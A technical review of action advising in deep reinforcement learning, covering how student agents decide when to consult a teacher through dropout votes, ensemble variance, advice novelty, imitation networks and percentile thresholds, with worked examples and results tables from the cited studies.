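Chen and colleagues considered the variance of the Q-values as a score, but it has no fixed scale, so they found it hard to say below which value the student should count as confident. They used votes instead. The student runs its network N times with dropout on, and each pass votes for the action with the highest Q-value. The student takes the action with the most votes, and the winning share is its certainty:

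certainty(s) = votes for the winning action / N

In the earlier example with five passes, action A had the highest Q-value on passes 1 and 4, and action B on passes 2, 3 and 5. The student takes B with a certainty of 3/5, or 60%. Unlike the average variance, which was 1.01 for the same state, this figure does not change with the size of the rewards. Gal had described a cruder score, the share of passes that do not select the most common option, and certainty is one minus that score.

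The vote share can rise with experience even when dropout's spread does not shrink. In the earlier calculation with two actions worth 0.50 and 0.52, a constant spread made an agent choose the worse action in 29% of rounds. With many passes, its certainty would stay at about 71% regardless of training time. With actions worth 0.50 and 0.60, the same spread gives a certainty of 99.5%. Training that widens the gap between Q-values raises certainty, which probably explains how the method can work despite Lemma 1.

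The same property makes the score misleading in some states. If two replies are equally good, the passes keep splitting their votes between them, however well the student knows the state. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018), from a different group, gives an example with two networks and two actions. In one state the networks output Q-values of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in another (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). The votes are split in both states, although choosing wrongly matters much more in the first. The paper's own score converts each network's Q-values into action probabilities and computes the mutual information, which is higher in the first state.

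A third weakness is that votes only measure whether the passes agree. A student whose passes all choose the same wrong action has a certainty of 100%. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) avoids this by comparing the passes with an expert's action. A novice learns to copy the expert. At each step it runs its network repeatedly with dropout and calculates the share of passes whose action lies within a fixed distance of the expert's. If the share reaches a threshold (0.6 in one experiment), the novice carries out its average action. Otherwise the expert acts. On a simulated running robot, the combined system performed as well as the expert alone during training, and the novice learned about as fast as under rules that gave it control more freely. But the method needs the expert's action at every step, so it protects the robot without reducing the amount of advice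 the expert must give.

### From past dialogues to the chance of consulting the teacher

The dialogue student computes its certainty at every turn, but no single turn triggers a consultation. At the end of each dialogue, the student averages its certainty over all turns. These averages vary a lot between dialogues, so it averages them over the last W dialogues. If W is 4 and the last four dialogues had averages of 0.66, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.68, the student's current certainty is 0.70.

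The chance of consulting the teacher depends on how far this moving average lies below a level the designer has set. Dividing the gap by the largest gap seen in the experiments gives a number λ between 0 and 1, and

chance = 1.618 − 1/(λ + 0.618)

The constants make the chance 0 when λ is 0, and 1 when λ is 1. Suppose the set level is 0.80 and the lowest moving average was 0.40. At a certainty of 0.70, λ is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 and the student consults the teacher in 47% of turns:

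| Moving average of certainty | λ | Chance of consulting | Chance if linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 47% | 25% |
| 0.76 | 0.1 | 23% | 10% |
| 0.80 or more | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Chen, Zhou and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials for Agent-Aware Dropout DQN* that a linear function caused a large loss of performance early in training. They chose a curve that keeps the teacher involved for longer and then withdraws it quickly. The same probability determines how often the student trains on a batch of the teacher's examples instead of its own. Teaching ends permanently once the moving average has stayed above the set level for W dialogues in a row.

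This trigger adapts to the student's progress but not to its current state. The student is equally likely to consult the teacher at every turn of a dialogue, so it may ask about a turn where all 32 passes agree and not about one where they split evenly. The trigger uses certainty to determine when the student can do without the teacher, rather than to choose the turns where help is most valuable. The designer must also set the certainty threshold below the value at which certainty settles, or the teaching never ends.

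### Safety and efficiency

Chen and colleagues wanted to measure the whole learning period, since users experience all of it. Their safety loss adds up, over all dialogues, how far the success rate falls below an acceptable rate:

safety loss = Σ max(0, 0.695 − success rate)

The acceptable rate is the teacher's own. A system that succeeds 59.5% of the time for 100 dialogues adds 10 to its safety loss. The efficiency loss compares the system with an ideal rate of 0.749 and multiplies each gap by the number of the dialogue:

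efficiency loss = Σ (dialogue number) × max(0, 0.749 − success rate)

A gap of 0.1 adds 10 to the measure at dialogue 100 and 900 at dialogue 9,000, so slow learning raises it much more than early mistakes do. The ideal rate is the final success rate of the voting student when it learned without a teacher.

Each method trained for 10,000 dialogues, and the results are averages of 40 runs. The dropout networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and a dropout rate of 0.2:

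| Method | Safety loss | Efficiency loss (× 10,000) | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a teacher** | | | |
| Plain DQN | 1,043.3 | 534.7 | 0.684 |
| Actor-critic agent | 1,020.8 | 299.0 | 0.727 |
| Dropout, one pass per decision | 321.4 | 249.1 | 0.709 |
| Dropout, vote of 32 passes | 258.0 | 75.6 | 0.749 |
| **With the rules as teacher** | | | |
| Actor-critic agent pre-trained on 500 of the teacher's dialogues | 176.9 | 205.4 | 0.726 |
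| Teacher acts for the first 500 dialogues | 48.8 | 58.0 | 0.751 |
| Certainty-based teaching, one replay buffer | 30.6 | 62.6 | 0.749 |
| Certainty-based teaching, two replay buffers | 18.6 | 53.5 | 0.751 |

The full method had the lowest safety loss, less than half that of a student whose teacher acted for the first 500 dialogues. All the taught DQNs and the voting student without a teacher ended at about the same success rate, so the benefit came during learning.

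It is less clear how much of this benefit came from the uncertainty score. With a single replay buffer, certainty-based teaching was safer than teaching for a fixed 500 dialogues but slightly less efficient, so the gain in efficiency depended on the second buffer. The certainty-based students also received the extra rewards, which the 500-dialogue student did not. Chen and colleagues did not test a teacher that withdrew gradually on a preset schedule, which might have avoided the sudden change at dialogue 500 just as well.

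In Chen and colleagues' comparison without a teacher, a single random dropout pass per decision cut the safety loss of a plain DQN by about two thirds. Voting over 32 passes raised the final success rate from 0.709 to 0.749. The single-pass agent seemed to settle too early on a mediocre policy. Tegho and colleagues, working on the same kind of restaurant task in the same year, found that the single-pass method, Thompson sampling with dropout, learned no faster than epsilon-greedy. The networks, reply sets and simulated users differed, and Chen and colleagues ran many more repetitions, but neither group identified the reason for the disagreement.

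The student also helped improve its teacher. Comparing their replies showed that a trained student often asked for the area of town in cases where the rules offered a restaurant. Adding a rule that did the same raised the teacher's success rate from 69.5% to 74.9%, and revising another rule raised it to 75.3%.

### Early, random and importance advising

Most teachers take more effort to consult than a set of rules, so the student usually has an advice budget, which limits how much advice it can receive. Asking when uncertain is one way to use this budget. Two alternatives are early advising, which uses it up at the start of training, and importance advising, which saves it for states where the teacher's Q-values differ widely between actions.

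A third simple rule, random advising, asks with a fixed probability at each step, usually one half, until the budget runs out.

Torrey and Taylor tested early and importance advising on Pac-Man with an advice budget of 1,000 steps, about half the length of one well-played game. One student described the game by 16 simple features and could learn only a modest policy, and early advising helped it a lot. The other used 7 carefully designed features and could learn to play much better, but early advising did not help it significantly compared with learning alone. Importance advising did slightly better than early advising for both students.

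In these two experiments, the best threshold for importance advising was 50 for the first teacher-student pair and 200 for the second, although the game was the same. Torrey and Taylor tried ten values for each teacher and reported the best one, which a student that learns a task only once cannot do.

Torrey and Taylor's mistake-correcting rule worked better still. The student announces its intended action, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the action is wrong. They treated this rule as an upper bound because the teacher must watch every step and the student must report every intended action. A student's own uncertainty score can be seen as a less demanding substitute, because it is meant to be high in states where a mistake is likely.

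### Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) built such a trigger, Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They objected that importance advising ignores what the student knows, so the teacher may repeat advice on familiar states and neglect new ones, and that it requires the teacher to watch the student all the time. Importance advising also needs a teacher with Q-values, which a human doesn't have.

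RCMP takes its score from an ensemble. The student's network ends in several heads, as in bootstrapped DQN. At every step the student

1. computes the variance of each action's Q-value over the heads and averages these variances over the actions;
2. asks the teacher for an action if the average is above a fixed threshold and some budget remains;
3. otherwise acts on its own policy, including its normal exploration;
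4. learns from the result in the usual way.

The formula in step 1 is dropout's average variance, computed over heads instead of passes. If the five rows of the earlier example came from five heads, the score would again be 1.01. This is above the thresholds used in the two tasks, 0.11 and 0.1, so the student would ask the teacher in either one. A threshold of 0.11 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.33 in an action's value.

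The researchers tested between 2 and 100 heads on a small grid. The score fell during training in every case, but with only two heads it jumped when the agent met new situations. More heads gave a smoother curve but needed more parameters. The main experiments used five heads.

In the grid, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and -1 for falling into a hole. Next to a hole, it had a 25% chance of falling in whatever it did. The teacher played perfectly and could give advice for up to 700 steps. Once the student's score crossed the threshold, the teacher advised it until the end of the episode. Over 200 repetitions, RCMP collected more reward than random advising or no advice, and tied with importance advising. RCMP stopped asking when its uncertainty dropped, so it used less advice than random and importance advising, which both used all 700 steps.

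The second task was the Atari game *Pong*, in which the first player to score 21 goals wins. The agent was an actor-critic, so RCMP measured uncertainty as the variance of the critic's estimates of the state's value. The teacher was an earlier agent that had learned to win 21–0. RCMP pulled ahead of the agent without advice after about one million of the three million training steps, and it beat random and importance advising while using less advice. The margin is less certain than in the grid, because the experiment had 20 repetitions and the published graph shows only 60% confidence intervals.

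Neither experiment compared RCMP with early advising. This matters because RCMP asked for nearly all its advice early in training, much as early advising does. RCMP's advantage over random and importance advising may therefore come from asking early rather than from asking in the right states.

The fixed threshold is another limitation. Rewards were between −1 and 1 in both tasks, which may be why nearly the same threshold worked for each. If a goal in *Pong* had been worth 10 points, a student with a threshold of 0.1 would have kept asking the teacher for much longer.

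### Uncertain states against random ones

*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* had already made the missing comparison in 2018. Its student asks for advice when its uncertainty score is higher than a chosen share of its recent scores, so the threshold changes with the scores. The teacher answers each request with five consecutive actions. The student also trains on an extra loss that pushes the value of the teacher's action above the values of the other actions, so it learns more from each piece of advice than an RCMP student does.

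The researchers used two scores. One was the mutual information over ten bootstrapped heads. The other came from a noisy network, whose final layer adds random noise to its weights and learns how large the noise should be. The variance of the best action's Q-value under this noise is the score. This table shows the median number of training steps before the student solved each task, over 20 runs:

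| Task | No advice | All advice at the start | Advice at random steps | Advice in uncertain states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bootstrapped heads** | | | | |
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,500 | 7,000 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 57,000 | 45,000 | 31,000 | 25,000 |
| Mountain Car | 210,000 | 170,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 260,000 | 310,000 | 217,500 | 205,000 |
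| **Noisy network** | | | | |
| CartPole | 13,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Acrobot | 114,000 | 73,000 | 55,000 | 8,000 |
| Mountain Car | 190,000 | 295,000 | 170,000 | 230,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 355,000 | 500,000 | 160,000 | 47,500 |

Asking in uncertain states beat spending the budget at the start in all eight rows, but a student that asked at random got most of the same advantage. With bootstrapped heads, using the uncertainty score took 6% to 19% fewer steps than asking at random. With the noisy network, it was several times faster than random asking on two tasks and slower on Mountain Car. For each task, the researchers also tuned the share of recent scores that triggered a request, though they found that it made little difference in most cases.

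These experiments used imperfect teachers on purpose. In a separate test on Lunar Lander, a teacher that played well but took random actions 40% of the time slowed the student's learning and lowered its final score. A teacher with a consistent but mediocre policy did little harm. Imperfect teachers are still a problem for newer methods. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared ways of consulting an expert during learning, using experts with poor tuning, biased actions or noisy observations. Each method did best on one kind of task and failed predictably on others.

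### Advice novelty and the late teacher

All of these triggers rely on low uncertainty being a sign that the student has learned something useful. This is reasonable when a teacher has been present from the start. But a teacher may arrive late, because of a communication fault or because it joins a group of agents after they have started. By then, the student may have settled on a poor policy and become certain of it. If it asks only when uncertain, it will not ask for the advice it needs.

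*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), by Ercüment Ilhan, Jeremy Gow and Diego Perez-Liebana, demonstrated this failure and proposed a remedy. It builds on their earlier method in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which asks for advice in novel states and measures novelty by random network distillation. The predictor network trains on every state that the student trains on, and its error is the novelty score, so a state's score falls whether or not a teacher has given advice there.

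The new method changes which states the network trains on. At each step with budget remaining, the student

1. computes the novelty n of the current state;
2. asks for advice with probability n/η, or with certainty if n exceeds η, where η is a fixed threshold;
3. if it asks, trains the network once on this state, which lowers the novelty of this state and similar ones.

With η = 0.001, a state with a novelty score of 0.0004 has a 40% chance of triggering a request for advice. Steps without advice leave the network unchanged, so the score reflects what the teacher has already covered. A student that has played alone for a long time therefore still has a high score everywhere when the teacher arrives.

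The researchers tested this on a grid of 9 by 9 cells. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal within 50 steps and 0 otherwise, and random actions replaced a tenth of its own. Students trained for 100,000 steps, and in one version the teacher joined only after 25,000. One student asked for advice based on the uncertainty of a noisy network and another asked in novel states, but neither learned from the late teacher. The advice-novelty student did, with budgets of both 5,000 and 50,000 requests.

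Dropout would probably have failed in the same way, because the spread of its predictions can be close to zero in a student that has received only zero rewards.

Step 3 has two other effects. The network learns as soon as the student receives advice, whereas an uncertainty score changes only after the new transition has been sampled from the replay buffer often enough to affect the Q-values. Until then, a student using an uncertainty score may ask again about states it has just received advice on. The single-example updates also let the network forget states it has not seen for a while, so their novelty rises and the student asks about them again. The paper describes this as useful because following advice once doesn't guarantee that the student has learned from it.

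The score's weakness is that it ignores what the student has learned by itself. In *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) criticise methods of this type for wasting advice in states where the student already has enough experience. They also criticise uncertainty-based methods because the student's own errors can make its uncertainty score misleading, especially early in training.

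When the teacher was present from the start, the differences between the triggers were smaller. The researchers trained students on the five MinAtar games for 1.5 million steps with budgets of 50,000 and 250,000. This table gives the average difference from early advising, measured by the final score and by the score over the whole training run:

| Rule for asking | Final score, budget 50,000 | Final score, budget 250,000 | Whole run, budget 50,000 | Whole run, budget 250,000 |
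|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% | −33.0% | −42.4% | −29.9% |
| At random | +5.6% | +15.9% | +13.9% | +37.0% |
| When uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% | +17.0% | +40.1% |
| In novel states | +17.0% | +10.8% | +22.5% | +26.5% |
| Where advice is novel | +20.3% | +17.1% | +23.3% | +31.4% |

One game, *Breakout*, accounts for much of the advantage over early advising. With the smaller budget, the uncertainty trigger reached a final score of 86.7 in that game, compared with 59.8 for early advising and 86.8 for random advising. Over the other four games, the uncertainty trigger beat early advising by only about 1% on average, and advice novelty by about 10%. The researchers suggest that students who ask less often do better in *Breakout*. The teacher mostly waits while the ball is in the air, and a student may learn more by moving around.

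The larger budget slowed learning for most triggers. A student that follows the teacher for too long rarely acts on its own decisions, so it collects little data on the mistakes it would make. In the 9-by-9 grid, early advising with 50,000 requests took up half the training run, and the student's performance collapsed.

Advice novelty still requires choosing a threshold, η. The researchers tuned it for each MinAtar game, to values from 0.001 to 0.05. The thresholds for the uncertainty trigger ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0025. The researchers reused the values tuned for the smaller budget when they tested the larger one, which probably contributed to the over-advising. Early advising has no threshold to tune, and with the smaller budget it came within a few per cent of the best trigger on three of the five games.

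## 2021: a threshold computed from the advice already collected

With most of the triggers described so far, the student uses each piece of advice only once and keeps no record of which kinds of screen the teacher has already advised on. When a similar screen comes up, the student may use part of its budget to ask again.

When there are few states, a student can store past advice in a table and reuse it. The master's thesis *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, 2022) describes the rules that Zhu and colleagues tried for this in 2020. One rule limited how many times the advice for each state could be reused, and another reused advice with a probability that fell over time. A table helps little when states rarely repeat exactly. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) tested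 a student that could reuse advice only in an identical state. The student reused advice 18 times on average while learning to balance a pole, and never while learning to walk as a simulated four-legged robot.

### Copying the teacher with a separate network

In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana replaced the table with a neural network. The student stores every advised state together with the teacher's action, and an imitation network, separate from the Q-network, trains on these pairs. It takes in a state and outputs a probability for each action. Training minimises

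loss = −Σ log(probability the network gives to the teacher's action)

If the teacher advised left, the pair adds 0.11 to the loss when the network gives left a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when the probability is 0.1. Researchers call training on this loss behavioural cloning. On its own it is unreliable, because the network outputs an action for every screen, including screens unlike any the teacher has advised on.

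The imitation network therefore uses dropout. The student runs it 100 times on the current state and computes the usual average variance, but over action probabilities instead of Q-values. Suppose the two available actions are left and right. In one state, five passes give left a probability of 0.98, 0.96, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.95, so the score is 0.0002. In another, they give 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, so the score is 0.068. Because training penalises variance on the states it includes, a low score should indicate that the teacher has already advised the student in a similar state.

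Applying dropout to a network that imitates the teacher, instead of to the Q-network, avoids several problems. The training targets are the teacher's actions rather than the agent's own estimates, so Lemma 2 does not apply. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 whatever the size of the rewards. Uncertainty scores can still be high in states without advice, even if the student has received only zero rewards. The spread also need not shrink at the rate of 1/√n, because the score only has to separate states the teacher has covered from the rest.

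The score still depends on the number of actions. If half the passes assign probability 1 to one action and the other half assign it to another, the score is 0.17 in a game with three actions but 0.03 in a game with 18, because the average includes all the actions that get probability 0 in every pass. The same disagreement is therefore less likely to exceed a fixed threshold in a game with more actions.

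### Replacing random moves with imitated ones

The student in this method spends its budget of 10,000 requests by early advising and then trains the imitation network on the answers. From that point on, it takes the network's most probable action when three conditions hold:

1. the epsilon-greedy rule has just called for an exploratory move;
2. reuse is on for the current episode, which happens with probability 0.5;
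3. the score is below 0.01.

Under the first condition, the student still acts on its own Q-values most of the time and can discover where they are wrong. The second leaves some episodes free of imitation, which keeps the replay buffer varied. Deciding once per episode also stops the student from switching between two ways of exploring within an episode. A higher threshold in the third condition means more reuse but less accurate imitation.

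The researchers tested the method on *Freeway*, *Pong* and the racing game *Enduro*, with three runs of 3 million steps per game. The advice covered about 0.3% of those steps. To measure accuracy, they recorded what the teacher would have advised at each reuse, without showing it to the student:

| Game | Final score without advice | Early advising | Early advising and reuse | Actions reused | Share correct |
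|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enduro* | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 67,198 | 54% |
| *Freeway* | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 104,770 | 85% |
| *Pong* | −2.78 | 6.66 | 13.35 | 72,581 | 68% |

The student thus reused 7 to 10 actions for each piece of advice it received. Reuse doubled the final score in *Pong*. In *Enduro*, it barely changed the final score, but the student learned faster, and the area under its learning curve was 27% larger than with early advising alone. *Freeway* had the most reuse and the most accurate imitation, but neither helped much.

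An imitation accuracy of 54% can still help the student, because the imitated action replaces a random one. In a game with six actions, such as *Pong*, a random action matches the teacher's only one time in six. For the same reason, a student that reused imitated actions without checking the dropout score might also have done better than one that moved at random. The researchers did not test such a student, so the experiment does not show how much the score contributed.

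The 100 passes made exploratory steps take up to twice as long. These steps made up about a tenth of a run, so the researchers estimate that reuse lengthens training by at most 10%.

### The 90th percentile of past scores

The earlier threshold of 0.01 came from trying out the games beforehand. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) instead computes the threshold from the stored advice. The student asks the teacher when its uncertainty score is above the threshold, and also reuses advice when the score is below it.

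At every step the student goes through three stages:

1. **Collection.** If it has budget left, and the score is above the threshold or the imitation network has not trained yet, the student asks the teacher and stores the answer.
2. **Imitation.** The network retrains when 2,500 new pieces of advice have arrived, or when 50,000 steps have passed and at least 1,250 have arrived. The student then recomputes the threshold.
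3. **Reuse.** If the student did not receive advice at this step, the score is below the threshold and reuse is on for the episode, it takes the imitated action. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

To recompute the threshold, the student runs the retrained network on every stored state and keeps the states where the network's most probable action matches the teacher's. The new threshold is the 90th percentile of those states' dropout scores.

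Suppose the student has stored 12 states and the network imitates ten of them correctly, with these scores:

0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0005, 0.0008, 0.0011, 0.0015, 0.0020, 0.0031, 0.0048, 0.0160

The 90th percentile is the ninth of the ten values, 0.0048. (Some software interpolates between the ninth and tenth values, which gives 0.0059.) If the next state scores 0.0030, the student reuses advice. If it scores 0.0090, the student asks the teacher, though the state would have counted as familiar under the old threshold of 0.01.

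The two states the network got wrong might have scores of 0.021 and 0.030. If the student included them, the 90th percentile of the 12 values would be 0.021, more than four times as high, and the student would trust the network in states where its imitation is doubtful. İlhan and colleagues similarly drop the tenth of the correct states with the highest scores, since these are likely to be outliers. They mention an alternative that would weigh how often a given threshold classifies states correctly and incorrectly, but they chose the simpler rule.

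Because the threshold is a percentile of the scores, if retraining makes every score ten times smaller, the threshold also becomes ten times smaller and the student's decisions stay the same. The adaptive threshold of Pîslar and colleagues has this property too, but it fixes how often the trigger fires. Here the student compares its current state with states on which it already has advice, so it asks less often as the advice covers more of the game. The method also works when the teacher arrives late. The imitation network cannot train before there is any advice, so the student asks as soon as the teacher appears, however settled its own policy is.

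### What each change contributed

İlhan and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games, adding *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest* to the earlier three. Training lasted 5 million steps, the advice budget was 25,000 requests, and there were three runs per game. The network had a dropout rate of 0.35, up from 0.2, and all the settings were the same in every game. To separate the effects of the changes, they added them one at a time:

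| Student | *Enduro* | *Freeway* | *Pong* | *Q\*bert* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,066 | 32.0 | 0.95 | 3,155 | 4,496 |
| Early advising | 1,131 | 32.1 | 3.73 | 2,278 | 6,538 |
| Random advising | 1,171 | 32.0 | 11.48 | 2,529 | 5,033 |
| Early advising and reuse, threshold 0.01 | 1,128 | 32.1 | 9.41 | 2,435 | 8,054 |
| The same with the automatic threshold | 1,118 | 32.3 | 10.48 | 2,359 | 7,851 |
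| The same with longer reuse | 1,102 | 32.1 | 11.21 | 3,764 | 8,083 |
| Full method, which also asks by score | 1,184 | 32.1 | 11.81 | 3,814 | 8,614 |

The automatic threshold performed about as well as the hand-tuned one, with final scores within 3% of each other in every game except *Pong*, where the automatic threshold did better. Its values were also close to 0.01 except in *Pong*. In that game, reuse rose from 0.5% to 0.9% of all steps and the accuracy of reuse fell from 80% to 75%, but the student learned faster at the start. The automatic threshold doesn't have to be tuned for each task. The designer still chooses the percentile, but the same value, 90, worked for all five games.

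The largest gain came from longer reuse. In the original method, imitated actions replaced only random ones, so reuse nearly stopped after 500,000 steps, when the student had almost stopped exploring at random. Under the new schedule, the student switches reuse on at the start of each episode with a probability that begins at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 between steps 500,000 and 2 million. In those episodes, imitated actions can replace any of the student's own. This raised reuse from about 1% of all steps to between 5% and 16%.

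However, most of the improvement in final scores comes from *Q\*bert*, where the score rose from 2,359 to 3,764. In the other four games, longer reuse changed the final score by less than the variation between runs. *Q\*bert* is also the game where a student without advice beat every student except the two with longer reuse, so 25,000 pieces of advice lowered the score there unless the student kept following the imitated teacher.

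The last two rows of the table differ only in when the student asks, so they show what the trigger adds to early advising. The full method finished ahead in four games and level in *Freeway*. The margins in *Pong* and *Q\*bert* were small, and in *Seaquest* the standard deviation of the student without the trigger was 1,105, twice the gap between the two methods. *Enduro* was the only game where the gap (82 points) exceeded both standard deviations. Three runs are too few to establish differences of this size.

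There is better evidence that the trigger changed which advice the student collected. İlhan and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the advised states from a run of *Seaquest*, and the states advised under the full method covered a wider area than those under early or random advising. In *Freeway*, the student soon asked much less often. They suggest this is because the player has little room to move, so most screens look alike.

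Random advising almost tied with the full method in *Pong* (11.48 against 11.81), *Enduro* and *Freeway*, without an imitation network or repeated passes. In *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest* it was far behind. But the random student did not reuse its advice, so its low scores in those two games may be due to the lack of reuse rather than to when it asked. İlhan and colleagues did not test a student that asked at random and reused the answers, which would have separated the two explanations.

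The *Pong* scores are also noisy. Early advising reached only 3.73 in this experiment, with a standard deviation of 4.9, but 6.66 in the earlier one, which used less advice and fewer steps. Sahir, İlhan and colleagues (2022) later ran a re-test with ten runs per game, in a workshop paper with the same title as Sahir's thesis. They found a wider gap in *Pong*, with 11.36 for the full method and 9.11 for random advising.

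### A threshold from states the network has trained on

The automatic threshold reflects how the network behaves on its own training examples. The first round of training consists of 200,000 updates with 32 examples each, so if the student has 2,500 pieces of advice by then, the network sees each about 2,560 times. After that much repetition, it may fit those screens so closely that its passes hardly vary on them but still vary on new screens that differ only slightly. The threshold would then be too low for the new screens.

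In the example with a threshold of 0.0048, suppose that new screens close to the stored ones have scores between 0.002 and 0.012. The network might imitate the teacher correctly on all of them, but the student would still ask for advice on many. Once its budget had run out, it would fall back on its own policy in states where it could have reused good advice. A designer could check for this by keeping some advice out of training and computing the threshold from that. The advice collected since the last retraining would not be a fair sample, because the student asked for it only where its scores were high.

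The reuse figures give a rough idea of how often screens looked unfamiliar. Under the schedule of İlhan and colleagues, the student can reuse advice in about 20% of all steps, if episodes have similar lengths throughout training. In *Freeway*, it reused advice in 18% of all steps, so the score was below the threshold in nearly nine in ten of the steps available. In *Enduro* and *Seaquest*, it reused advice in only 4.8% of all steps, or about a quarter of those available. Some of the screens in the remaining available steps were probably unlike anything the teacher had advised on, especially in *Enduro*, where the scenery and weather change during the race. Others may have been familiar but still scored above the threshold. The accuracy of the imitated actions above the threshold would distinguish the two cases, but the published figures cover only the actions that the student reused.

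The score can also be too low for an unfamiliar screen, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. With two actions, the network converts the gap between its two raw outputs into a probability. If three passes give gaps of 2, 3 and 4, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, and the score is about 0.002. If they give 8, 10 and 12, the gaps vary twice as much, but all three probabilities are above 0.999 and the score is almost zero. An unfamiliar screen that produces a large gap may therefore look more familiar than a stored one. Dropout is applied only in the network's last layers, so the score also misses any novelty that the image-processing layers filter out.

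Wei and colleagues later kept the percentile rule, also training an imitation network with a dropout rate of 0.35 and 100 passes, and setting the threshold so that 90% of the stored states fall below it. They include the states that the network imitates wrongly. If those states have higher scores, including them can only raise the threshold. They use dropout only to decide when to reuse advice, and decide when to ask for it by comparing the current state's features with those of past states. To encourage the student to learn from reused advice, they add to its reward a bonus that fades to zero during training. In tests on six Atari games, removing the imitation network and the bonus together made the student learn more slowly. This supports reusing advice but does not test the threshold separately.

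Hand-set thresholds remain a problem for methods without dropout. Liang and Cruz train a network to turn the last 16 states into a list of numbers, and reuse advice from past situations whose lists are similar enough. On a scale where 1 means the lists point in the same direction, they chose thresholds of 0.95 for balancing a pole, 0.995 for a version of that task with continuous forces and 0.97 for the four-legged robot. Small changes to these thresholds greatly altered how often the student reused advice. With a lower threshold, the robot learned faster at first but kept following advice that no longer suited it and never settled on a good policy. The percentile rule could supply such a threshold too, since it needs only a list of scores for the stored states.

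İlhan's doctoral thesis, *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning via Action Advising*, presents automatic tuning as a way to use action advising in new tasks with little human intervention. But the imitation network learns only from the teacher's answers, so its score, like advice novelty, does not reflect what the student has learned by itself. Sahir lists this dependence on the model of the teacher as one of the method's limitations.

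## 2022–2026: a threshold computed from the agent's own past uncertainty

In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, İlhan and colleagues went back to using the student's own uncertainty to decide when it asks for advice, so that the uncertainty score would reflect what the student has learned on its own. They kept the imitation network only for reusing advice. Because a student's Q-values have no fixed scale, no single threshold suits every game, so their student computes its threshold from its own recent uncertainty scores.

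### A second network beside the student

Sahir and colleagues did not put dropout in the student's Q-network, although that would have been the simplest way to get a dropout score for the student. Dropout adds random variation to a learning process that already has plenty, so they expected the student to need more training, or to play worse after the same amount. They did not test this, and the dialogue students of 2017 did better with dropout than without it, so whether dropout hurts the student may depend on the task.

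Instead, they train a second network with the student's layout plus a dropout layer with a rate of 0.2. The second network learns from the same batches of stored transitions and the same targets as the student, but never chooses an action. To score a state, the student runs the second network 100 times and computes the usual average variance of the Q-values. This works with any design of student, and the student can switch the second network off when it no longer needs a score. The method requires training a second network and running 100 extra passes for each decision.

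The score measures the second network's uncertainty, which Sahir and colleagues argue is a fair substitute for the student's because both networks learn from the same data. But the student supplies every target as a single number per transition, so uncertainty about a room does not reach the corridor that leads to it. The dropout rate is also fixed, so Lemma 1 applies and the spread need not shrink with experience.

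### The 70th percentile of recent scores

The student stores its scores in a buffer that holds at most 10,000 of them. While it has advice budget left, it does the following at every step:

1. If its Q-network has not trained yet, it asks the teacher. Training starts when the replay buffer holds 10,000 transitions.
2. Once training has started, it computes the score of the current state and adds it to the buffer of scores.
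3. If that buffer holds fewer than 200 scores, it asks.
4. Otherwise, it sets the threshold to the 70th percentile of the buffer and asks if the current score is higher.
5. If it did not ask, it takes the imitation network's action, provided that reuse is on for the episode and the imitation network's own score is below a second threshold.
6. In all other cases, it follows its own policy.

The second threshold comes from the 90th-percentile rule of 2021. When the budget runs out, only steps 5 and 6 still affect what the student does.

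Suppose that the buffer holds ten scores, the last of which belongs to the current state:

0.06, 0.02, 0.11, 0.04, 0.30, 0.03, 0.08, 0.05, 0.15, 0.13

In ascending order, the ten scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.30. The 70th percentile is the seventh value, 0.11. The current score of 0.13 is higher, so the student asks. If the current score had been 0.07, the seventh value would have been 0.08, and the student would not have asked.

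The 2021 method used a single score to separate states to ask about from states where the student could reuse advice. With two scores, the student can be uncertain about a screen that the imitation network handles confidently, so it uses a request on a question that network could probably have answered. The student can also be certain of its own choice and still copy the teacher, because step 5 does not use the student's score. Sahir and colleagues suggest changing both behaviors in future work.

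Under the start-up rule, the student asks for about 10,200 pieces of advice before the threshold takes effect, which is 41% of its budget of 25,000. Sahir and colleagues had lowered the starting point for training from 50,000 transitions to 10,000 so that useful scores would be available early. With the old setting, the student would have used its whole budget before computing any scores.

### How often the student asks

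When the student's scores are stable, the percentile determines how often it asks. If the current score comes from the same distribution as the scores in the buffer, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. It therefore has a 30% chance of being in the top 30%, whether the scores are around 0.001 or around 1,000.

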